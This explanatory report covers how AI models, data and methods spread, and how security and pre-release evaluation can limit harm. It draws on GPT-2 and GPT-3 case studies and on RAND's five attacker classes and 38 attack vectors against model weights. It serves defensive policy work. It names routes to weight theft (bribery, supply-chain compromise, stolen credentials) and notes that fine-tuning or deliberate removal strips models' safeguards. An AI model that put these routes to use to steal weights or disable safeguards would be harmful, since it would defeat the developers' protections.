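# Information security and pre-release impact evaluation as ways to limit harm from published AI models, data and methods

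## How AI artifacts spread and what developers can do before release

Organisations that develop artificial intelligence (AI) produce files and know-how that other people can copy. The best-known example is a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and alter it. Datasets, program code and design techniques also spread between developers. Most of this exchange is useful or harmless, but some of it could give people a capable tool for hacking, fraud or weapons research that they could never have built themselves.

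A developer can limit the harm from the spread of its models, data and methods in two ways before release. Information security keeps outsiders and disloyal staff from taking what the developer wants to keep private. A pre-release impact evaluation systematically assesses the harm that publication could enable, early enough to change whether, when and to whom the developer publishes. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier (2022) called both measures critical to keeping the harm small, though he had not closely studied the costs and benefits of better security. Neither measure stops a competitor from building and publishing something just as capable, so how much harm they prevent depends heavily on how long the rest of the field needs to catch up.

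### Artifacts and the routes they take

Cottier calls any product of AI research and development an artifact, such as trained models, code, datasets and algorithmic insights (techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train). Diffusion is the spread of artifacts from one actor to another, whether companies, states or individuals. The term covers equivalents as well as copies, so a company that trains its own version of a rival's model has acquired the artifact even if it never obtained the rival's files. That version can be misused in the same ways as the original.

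Cottier also ranked artifacts by the harm that publishing them can do, with algorithmic insights first, followed by training data, models, software tools and training code. Models came only third because his main concern was competition among the leading developers, who can turn a good idea into a model themselves. The order is surely different for a criminal without a data centre, with trained weights at the top.

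AI artifacts spread most widely through open publication, in which the developer uploads the artifact for anyone to download. A model whose weights are available this way is called an open-weight model. A leak can also make an artifact available to anyone, when someone with legitimate access shares the files without the developer's consent, as happened with Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023.

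Theft differs from a leak mainly in who ends up with the model. A criminal group or intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it private, so the thief gains access but the public does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because a competent spy would leave little evidence of a theft.

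Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only an account with the service, not a break-in, and the new model imitates some of the original's abilities. In July 2026 senior US officials accused Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, of distilling American models. The Transformer newsletter issue *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* pointed out that it is unknown how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. Developers combine these routes, and an outsider often cannot tell which one a rival took.

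Developers can also replicate a model from a published description by copying the architecture and training a new model from scratch. Cottier counts the attempt as a success if the new model performs within two per cent of the original on the same tests. He calls it incremental research when developers change a published method slightly and get a model that is as good or better. The distinction hardly matters for judging harm, because in both cases developers get a comparable model from a description, without a copy of the original.

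Independent discovery happens when two groups arrive at the same result without needing a description of each other's work, often because they start from the same earlier research. OpenAI described the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Cottier estimated that without the published papers, another group would have found either an equally capable model or the regularities behind GPT-3 after about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

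Time alone makes replication and independent discovery easier. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to two trends that multiply each other. Computation gets cheaper every year, and better algorithms need less of it to reach a given performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For GPT-3, they cite a cost of at least $4.6 million in 2020 and a company's claim two years later to have matched it for a tenth of the price. A capability that only the richest developer can afford today becomes affordable to a dozen others later, even if nobody leaks anything. The richest developer usually has something stronger by then, but the older capability still spreads.

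The two measures reach these routes very unevenly.

| Route | Information security | Pre-release impact evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | No effect | Can close it, by changing the decision to publish |
| Leak | Can close it | No effect |
| Theft | Can close it | No effect |
| Distillation | Little effect, because the copier uses ordinary access | Little effect, unless the developer withholds access too |
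| Replication from a published description | No effect once the description is out | Helps only if the evaluators assess the paper as well as the weights |
| Independent discovery | No effect | No effect |

"Can close" overstates the effect in every row where it appears. Security lowers the probability of a leak or theft, but not to zero. An evaluation helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result. The measures also depend on each other. A developer that evaluates a model, finds it dangerous and withholds it has achieved little if the files are easy to steal, and even excellent security no longer limits access once the developer publishes the weights.

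### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Developers can keep a model for internal use, offer it through a website or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests to the model), or publish the weights, perhaps with the training data and code. The largest difference between these options is whether the weights are public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) divides the options at that point because users who have the weights can copy, modify, host and pass on the model without the developer seeing it.

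Until others can download a model, it runs on computers that the developer controls or can at least switch off. The developer can monitor requests, ban an abusive user, add a filter, or replace the model for every customer at once. None of these measures works perfectly. Users find ways around filters, and if a company lets customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples), that training can override the safeguards. But the developer can try again after a mistake.

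Once a model's weights are public, its developer loses nearly all control over them. As Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, the developer can ask the sites that distribute the files to stop, but it cannot revoke the copies people already have, and those people can share them directly with one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal from the big hosting sites is still a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though motivated ones can find a copy stored or rehosted elsewhere. For example, after the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, it emerged that the model could produce sexual images of children. It was eventually withdrawn, but it still circulated widely in December 2025, as Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

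The number of copies makes recalling a model even less plausible. Users were downloading gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, more than three million times a month according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Many of the copies in circulation have also been altered. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted hundreds of gpt-oss variants whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Removing the safeguards from a large model takes some skill and hardware, but only one team has to do it. That team can then publish the altered version for ordinary users to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). They wrote the framework jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models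 itself.

Tse and colleagues also point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. If a developer holds back a harmless model for three months, the public loses three months of its benefits. If it publishes a dangerous one, it cannot undo the release. This is the main argument for evaluating models before release and for opening access in stages, so that problems can surface while the developer can still stop. It is also why approval for one kind of access should not carry over to another. The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote this rule into its release policy of 3 December 2026. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reported that, under the policy, clearance for the website or API does not authorise publishing the weights.

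Hosted access is only partly reversible. A company can shut down its service, but it cannot recall the answers it has already given. If somebody has saved enough of them to train another model, the company can no longer withdraw that part of the capability.

### Marginal risk

Irreversible publication is no great worry if what gets out adds nothing to what people could do already. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the amount by which they raise the risk of intentional misuse above the level that closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. For a single release decision it is a difference of two expected harms:

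marginal risk = E[harm if released] − E[harm if not released]

The E stands for expected value. To compute it, one multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In practice nobody has the numbers for this, so evaluators estimate parts of it.

The expected harm from releasing an artifact is the harm people would do with it, in its original or modified form, after accounting for defences that would stop some of them. Testing a model only as the developer ships it will underestimate this harm, since anyone can remove the safeguards.

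People tend to forget the expected harm if an artifact is not released, which is never zero. It includes harm from the same crimes committed with search engines, textbooks, existing software and rival models, as well as the possibility that the artifact leaks anyway or that somebody else soon publishes an equivalent. Marginal risk is the expected harm if the artifact is released minus this baseline. A language model that recites facts about a dangerous virus therefore adds almost no marginal risk on that count if a quick search finds the same facts, even though it may look alarming in a demonstration.

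Kapoor and colleagues broke the estimate of added risk into six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who is behind it, describes the risk without open models, describes existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said this did not make those studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

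The marginal risk of open models depends on the kind of misuse. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in February 2024, judged it low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. The paper judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let non-experts make pictures of a particular person, the developers could not enforce any limits, and victims already existed. According to the paper, such assessments would change as models and defences did. The judgement on vulnerabilities in particular rested on what models could do at the time.

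The result also depends on what the analyst compares the release with. Set against keeping the model entirely private, open release may add a lot of risk. Set against offering the same model through an API whose filters are easy to get round, it may add rather little. Kapoor and colleagues allow either baseline, provided the analyst says which one is in use and does not assume that the closed alternative is safe. (A further difficulty, that many small increases can add up to a large one, concerns how developers use the measure over a series of releases.)

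The marginal risk of releasing an artifact depends on when it is released. While the artifact stays secret and nobody else has an equivalent, releasing it could make a large difference to the expected harm. Once an equivalent becomes public, the expected harm without release rises to about the level of the expected harm with it, so the marginal risk falls towards zero. Secrecy therefore limits harm mainly in the period before then. If each month of secrecy in that period avoids roughly the same harm, the total avoided is that monthly amount multiplied by the number of months.

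### How many months security buys

A small calculation with invented figures shows what determines the number of months of delay. A developer decides to keep secret a model that it could publish today. Each month, if the model has not already leaked to the public, it leaks with probability p. A rival will publish an equivalent after T months, which ends the delay whatever the developer does.

Count a month as gained if it ends with no leak so far. The first month is gained with probability 1−p. The second is gained only if two months in a row pass without a leak, which has probability (1−p)², and month number k has probability (1−p)^k. Adding these up to month T gives the number of months that the developer can expect to gain:

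expected delay = (1−p) + (1−p)² + … + (1−p)^T

Suppose better security cuts the monthly leak probability from 5% to 1%.

| Rival publishes an equivalent after | Expected delay at p = 5% | Expected delay at p = 1% | Gain from better security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.0 months | 5.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 12 months | 8.7 months | 11.2 months | 2.5 months |
| 36 months | 16.0 months | 30.1 months | 14.1 months |
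| Never | 19 months | 99 months | 80 months |

Security is most valuable when rivals are far from having an equivalent. Making leaks five times less likely gains the developer a little over three weeks if a rival is six months behind, but more than a year if the rival is three years behind.

This is because a longer secret has more chances to leak, and an early leak loses more of the remaining time. For small p, (1−p)^k is close to 1−kp, so summing over T months shows that the developer loses about p × T(T+1)/2 months to leaks. The loss therefore grows roughly with the square of T. At p = 1%, it is about a fifth of a month when T is 6 and about six months when T is 36.

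The table also shows that extending a developer's lead by 30 months, from six months to three years, adds 24 months of delay if the leak probability is 1%, but only 11 if it is 5%. A developer with a long lead and poor security will probably not keep the secret long enough to use most of that lead.

For general-purpose models in 2026, the short rows look more realistic than the long ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), in July 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3 took first place on a well-known leaderboard for front-end coding (the parts of a program that users see) within a day of its release. It displaced Fable 5, then the most advanced model offered by the US company Anthropic. A result on one leaderboard for one kind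 of programming does not show that two models are equivalent, and Transformer still placed K3 behind the American frontier. T also differs between capabilities of the same model. A rival may match a model at writing web pages within weeks but need years to match it at something rarer and more dangerous, and the long rows would then apply to that danger.

The calculation simplifies by giving all attackers the same p and treating every loss as a public leak. In practice, security improvements stop opportunists long before they stop states, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Theft by one government also does different damage from a public upload. It may be worse if that government is the user the developer feared most, or nearly irrelevant if the government could soon have built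 the model itself. The calculation also holds p and T fixed, although a longer lead makes a model a more attractive target, and a developer may shorten T by publishing its methods or selling access to the model.

It also counts every month of delay as equally valuable. Pilz and colleagues argue that the months before a dangerous capability spreads matter because defenders can use them, for instance by using the strongest model to find and repair software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. If that repair takes four months, a three-month delay achieves much less than a four-month one, and a fifth month adds little. In biology, where they think attack may have a lasting advantage over defence, extra months may only postpone the harm.

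The largest omission is the benefit of publication. Open weights let researchers inspect a model directly, let hospitals and firms run it without sending their data to anyone else, and let people adapt it to languages that its developer ignored. Delaying release also delays these benefits, and if the model is too weak to be dangerous, the delay prevents no harm. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework offers no way to weigh these benefits against marginal risk and does not account for what is lost by not releasing a model.

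## GPT-2 and GPT-3: how long withholding a model delayed others

OpenAI made the best-documented early attempts to limit harm by withholding a model, first with GPT-2 and then with GPT-3. It withheld the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months in 2019, but two students published an equivalent after six months. It never published the weights of GPT-3, and about two years passed before outsiders could download a comparable model. The second delay was longer mostly because GPT-3 cost more to train.

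### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It can continue almost any opening with a few paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes and at first published only the smallest. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

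OpenAI chose a staged release, publishing GPT-2 in steps and studying its effects between them. Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so the company released the versions from smallest to largest, measured in parameters (another word for weights).

| Month in 2019 | Version published | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper describing the method |
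| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | The first edition of OpenAI's report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A revised edition of the report |

Meanwhile OpenAI gave several university groups early access to the larger versions so that they could study misuse.

Researchers at Cornell University showed people news stories, some from the New York Times and some generated by GPT-2, and asked whether the stories were credible. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two largest versions the figure was around 75%, statistically about the same as for the real articles. The researchers had picked the best generated stories by hand, so the experiment measured what a propagandist could achieve with some editing, and a fully automatic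 system would have done worse. Because the two largest versions scored alike and anyone could already download the smaller of them by November, publishing the full model added very little risk on this measure.

Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies (white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism) and got models that produced propaganda for each. This showed that an extremist group with some technical skill could do the same, but not that any group wanted to, or that the results would persuade more people than the propaganda such groups already write.

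Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs distinguished GPT-2's text from human text 88% of the time for the smallest version, but only 74% for the largest. OpenAI's later detector, built from the language model RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate on text from the largest version, but OpenAI warned that this was still too low to rely on the detector alone. If one in a hundred posts on a website were machine-written and a detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written posts among 10,000. It would also flag 495 posts written by people, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

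OpenAI also monitored public online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no clear case of large-scale misuse. Those people seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of its announcement. A competent government agency would be unlikely to discuss its plans on a public forum, so this monitoring was more likely to detect misuse by amateurs than by states.

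### The replication by two students

In August 2019, days after OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated the full model and published the weights for anyone to download. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had provided free. Withholding the full model therefore delayed others by a little over six months, counted from the day OpenAI could have published it to the day others could use an equivalent. OpenAI withheld its own version for another two and a half months, which achieved almost nothing.

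Some people who could have ended the delay earlier chose not to. A student at the Technical University of Munich also worked on a replication but decided not to publish it after talking with OpenAI and others. The Israeli company AI21 Labs trained a model like GPT-2 and followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question, though it disagreed with them about the risk. Such voluntary restraint can clearly help, but a single team that disagrees with it can end the delay.

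The decision annoyed many researchers. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and complained that outsiders could not check or build on its results without the model. In its February announcement, OpenAI had conceded that others could reproduce the model and called its decision an experiment. It argued that withholding the weights would initially limit how many groups could publish them and give the field time to discuss publication norms. The complaint about research was partly justified, although the smaller versions and early access for partners reduced the harm. Whatever OpenAI intended, its warning did draw the attention of people who wanted to misuse the model.

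The staged release of GPT-2 probably prevented little harm, because the model was too weak to cause much. Even the larger versions were followed by little visible misuse. The staged release was more useful as practice, since it produced methods for studying misuse and showed how quickly a determined outsider could match the model when training was cheap.

### How long others took to match GPT-3

GPT-3 was much harder to replicate than GPT-2. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many, and OpenAI offered it only through an API. Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities cover the period from the publication of the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 to late 2022.

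Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was trained to predict the next piece of text, used all its parameters for every piece it processed, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. (GPT-3 took about three times that.) He used the amount of computation as a measure of ability, but admitted that it is a rough one because a developer can waste any amount of computation. He studied nine models in depth, including GPT-3. Seven met the definition, and he added two weaker ones, PanGu-alpha from China and GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, because their shortcomings showed what was hard.

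DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but did not disclose it for another year. The first company after OpenAI to announce a GPT-3-like model was the South Korean firm Naver, with HyperClova in May 2021. By the spring of 2022 there were nine such models by Cottier's count, none of which outsiders could freely download.

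In May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Cottier guessed that about a thousand people would qualify. Soon afterwards, BigScience, a large research collaboration, released BLOOM, which was open to anyone.

The delay was probably longer than 23 months. Cottier counted OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3 because its scores averaged about 2% lower on 14 shared tests, which just met his threshold. In January 2023 he added that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. He was also 90% confident that, as of mid-November 2022, nobody could immediately download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The Chinese model GLM-130B came close in August 2022, but users needed its developers' approval to download it. The delay before anyone could download a truly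 equivalent model was therefore more like two and a half years.

Outsiders could use GPT-3 through the API throughout this period. The delay was in obtaining the weights, which would have let them run the model without OpenAI monitoring its use or setting the rules.

### Money, skill and knowing that it would work

Computing was the main obstacle for most developers. Cottier estimated that computing for a typical GPT-3-like project cost 16 times as much as the project's salaries, with a 90% range of three to 81 times. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost perhaps $660,000, a small sum by comparison.

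| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta paid much less partly because it trained on newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. Published research and free software had also made the engineering easier. A follower could therefore cut the cost by a factor of seven or eight by waiting two years. But $6 million was still far more than two students with donated computing time could afford. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but could not get enough chips. Its best model, GPT-NeoX-20B, took about a sixth as much computation to train as GPT-3 and performed clearly worse.

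Engineering skill came second. Training a model this large means splitting it across hundreds or thousands of chips and keeping them all busy, which few people had done before. Money can partly replace this skill. Cottier thought a team with about $10 million for computing would have room for mistakes and would need only about four people, with a combined two years of full-time experience training large language models. A team with $2 million would have almost no room for mistakes, and only the top three to seven laboratories would have the people and hardware to succeed.

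Google and DeepMind already had the money, chips and engineers. According to Rethink Priorities, they lacked only the conviction that making language models bigger would work so well and so predictably. The GPT-3 paper convinced them, so OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights did almost nothing to slow its strongest competitors, although it held back almost everybody else for about two years.

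How much the paper sped them up is hard to pin down. Cottier first estimated how much earlier GPT-3 arrived than people in the field would have expected, by combining three guesses. The average trend in training computation pointed to a model of that size 25 months later than it actually came. A version of the trend that allowed for unusually ambitious projects gave two months. One researcher thought that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories forward by about a year. Cottier gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

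0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

The result looks more precise than it is, since its inputs range from two to 25 months. Cottier then lowered it to six months as his best guess of the actual effect on Google and DeepMind, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. He had reason to lower it. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told him that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, found GPT-3 impressive engineering but not surprising. The direction of the effect seems fairly well supported, but the six-month figure is an informed guess.

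### The diffusion cascade

A developer who wants to copy a closed model can usually build on datasets, software, smaller models and details of methods that other groups have published. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of the things needed to build a model speeds up the spread of the model itself.

He rated free software for training large models as the strongest driver. OpenAI never published its GPT-3 training software, so others had to write their own. The most important replacement was Megatron-LM, which the chip maker Nvidia first published in 2019 with a language model based closely on GPT-2. Nvidia had a commercial reason to publish it, because the software encouraged people to train large models on Nvidia's chips. Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, later said that with this code and enough money a high-school student could train a model like GPT-2.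 Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience built on Megatron-LM for their much larger models.

Published data also contributed to the cascade. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, compiled and published a large collection of text called the Pile as part of its own attempt to replicate GPT-3. That attempt failed, but Meta used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3.

Publishing even small details saved other developers time. Before training a model, developers must choose settings such as how strongly each batch of examples changes the weights, and finding good values takes many trial runs. The GPT-3 paper listed OpenAI's values, and EleutherAI, which could not afford its own search, probably saved a few weeks by using them as a guide. Cottier estimated that publishing the settings saves a copier about 8% of the computing bill.

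Cottier also estimated how much time groups lost when resources weren't available. The lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks, and the lack of a ready dataset delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks. These delays are short compared with the two-year delay caused by the cost of computing, and they matter little to a rich company. They could still add up for a small group, particularly if a developer keeps its tools, data and settings secret together.

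The cascade helps explain why GPT-2 spread so much faster than GPT-3. OpenAI published working smaller versions of GPT-2 at every step, so anyone trying to replicate the full model could study the same design at a smaller scale, but it released no weights for smaller versions of GPT-3. Cottier pointed to this difference and to the roughly hundredfold difference in training computation. The computation surely mattered more, because someone who has a small model still needs the computation to train a large one from scratch.

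### Late papers and loud demonstrations

OpenAI also kept GPT-3 secret for a while. Cottier's best guess is that training finished in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out, and that a team in a hurry could have published four months sooner. DeepMind waited twelve months to publish Gopher, about nine months longer than it needed to.

OpenAI and DeepMind both seem to have delayed publication partly on purpose. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed its paper out of concern about advanced AI, adding, "But it's months, it doesn't really count." The wait was tense because a rival could have published first. DeepMind's motive for delaying the Gopher paper is less certain. Irving said that DeepMind had withheld the model's weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier supposes that it delayed the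 paper for the same reason.

Cottier believes that both delays significantly slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models, but he did not calculate by how much. His indirect argument is that if Google and DeepMind needed the GPT-3 paper to prompt them to pursue similar models, then publishing it later made them start later. By this reasoning, four extra months of secrecy could delay another laboratory by about four months at most, and by less if it was already on its way to finding the idea itself.

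OpenAI tried to avoid drawing attention to the GPT-3 paper when it eventually published it. It wrote the text to avoid excitement, discussed the model's weaknesses at length and left out the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. This worked for about seven weeks, during which Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. In July 2020, early users of the API began posting what they had made with it, and searches peaked in the week of 19 July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from that month and found that the most popular showed GPT-3 writing working computer code.

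OpenAI thus drew attention to GPT-3 by letting outsiders try it, even though its paper was dull. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software. That ranking is less certain than the others. Cottier, who made the ranking, says he could not separate the effect of the public excitement from that of the paper, or from what people at other laboratories had heard privately. DeepMind finished Gopher only five months after the July excitement and had begun the work much earlier. Publicity more plausibly mattered for companies that had not yet started, though the evidence does not separate that effect from others either.

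### What Cottier recommended

Cottier thought that controlling access to computing power was the most promising way to slow the spread of dangerous models. This was because he expected AI progress to keep requiring more computing power, and because computing power seemed the easiest input to govern. He left the details to other researchers and concentrated on insights, data and security.

The GPT-3 paper's effect on Google and DeepMind led him to advise staff at the leading laboratories to discuss privately how to disclose fewer important techniques. His example was DeepMind's discovery, published in 2022, that developers should train smaller models on more text, which reduced the computation needed to match GPT-3 by about two thirds. He guessed that careful persuasion had a 20% chance, with a range of 1% to 50%, of leading the top developers to publish one fewer insight of that importance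 a year. He also urged developers to check whether they were really in a race before rushing out a paper for fear that someone else would publish first.

He advised developers not to publish large new datasets. If outsiders had a good use for a dataset, its owner could let them train models on it without giving them a copy, which he called structured access. He supported the same approach for the most capable models if the benefits to research or business were strong enough.

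He also said that the top developers should spend more on security, but his cases offer little evidence for this. He knew of no theft or leak of a GPT-3-like model. Two security specialists at Anthropic, one writing to him and the other speaking in a published interview, could not name a theft of any AI model. He reasoned that as models become more valuable and developers publish less, stealing a model becomes more attractive relative to building one. Security would also matter more if computing became cheap, since secret techniques would then be one of the few remaining obstacles to building a model.

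These recommendations depend on whether other models spread as GPT-3 did, and Cottier acknowledged that his evidence was limited. He studied only a few cases, all from one kind of AI. Many of his estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten, many of his conclusions rested on argument and intuition, and he mostly did not account for developments after August 2022. He said that if his cases did not generalise at all, his stated probabilities for the broader claims would shift by about 20 percentage points on average.

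One reader pointed out that much smaller organisations had matched DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, far faster than anyone matched GPT-3. Cottier estimated in reply that training Stable Diffusion, the open image generator, would have cost about 1/36 as much as training GPT-3, because it needed about a sixth of the computation and used chips about six times as efficient. This fits his view that computing was the main obstacle. It also means that GPT-3's two-year delay reflected its unusually high cost, and that a developer who withholds a cheaper model should expect a delay closer to GPT-2's six months.

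### His forecasts in 2026

In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less on average in future. He expected them to protect their lead and trade secrets, and to worry about regulation and misuse.

His prediction about methods has proved correct. In all nine of his cases, the developer had published details of the model's design and training. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, design, training data and amount of computation, citing both competition and safety. Weights are a weaker test of his prediction because leading developers were already withholding those of their best models in 2022. OpenAI has since become slightly more open by publishing the weights of the gpt-oss models, though it still withholds those of its most capable models.

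Cottier also expected a reaction against the secrecy, and gave a 70% chance that for the next five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately publish its own. He had Meta in mind, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have since taken over much of that role. At the end of 2025, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The leading developers did become more secretive, as he predicted, but withholding the weights of a general-purpose model now delays others for much less time than it did with GPT-3.

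## RAND's security levels for model weights and what developers have adopted

In 2022, Cottier advised the leading developers to spend more on security, but the cases he studied did little to show what they should buy. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, addressed this question in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It sorted attackers into five classes and set out what a developer would have to do to protect its weights from each. The lower levels of protection resemble good practice at any technology company. No company could reach the highest level when RAND wrote the report, and the standard that Anthropic adopted a year later is well below it.

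RAND concentrated on weights because they contain the results of everything expensive in AI development. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Weights are also easier to guard than know-how, because they can take up a terabyte or more and few people need to read them directly, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's design.

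### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacity categories, or OC1 to OC5. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | Typical attackers |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random |
| OC2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort, usually against whoever is easiest to break into |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
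| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their routine operations |
| OC5 | The most capable states in the few operations that matter most to them |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency's operations can fall into two of them. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations, in which a dedicated team tailors its research and tools to a single target. To work out which class it faces, a developer therefore has to guess both how skilled a state is and how much it wants the developer's model.

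OC3 awkwardly combines outside gangs with the company's staff. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the necessary measures only partly overlap.

### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, which are methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does |
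|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits software flaws to take control of a computer |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtains passwords or other login details, often by deceiving staff |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks the system that checks who may log in |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a badly configured system or a poorly protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks machine-learning software, or reconstructs a model from its answers |
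| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, or reaches computers that have no internet connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Enters the premises or tampers with equipment; the extreme case is a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromises a supplier of equipment, software or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extorts or plants an employee |

RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that had never become public. Many of the vectors are mundane. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

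A developer has to cover all nine categories, because attackers will look for the one with the weakest defenses. They can bribe an engineer even if the software is flawless, or steal a spare copy of the weights left on an unprotected server even if the engineers were carefully vetted.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It asked them to rate how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high), in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. A vector counted as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if the theft needed further steps. RAND then showed the experts its draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them in person.

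The published scores are rough. Many experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, so RAND had to estimate the central view. It overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

A low score also understates the risk from repeated attempts, because it describes a single operation. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

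Eight attack vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a security team used to dealing with criminals could easily overlook them. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary computer attacks and the weaker classes, but disagreed far more about spies, suppliers, physical intrusion and states in general. RAND thought its scores might well underestimate what states can do. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

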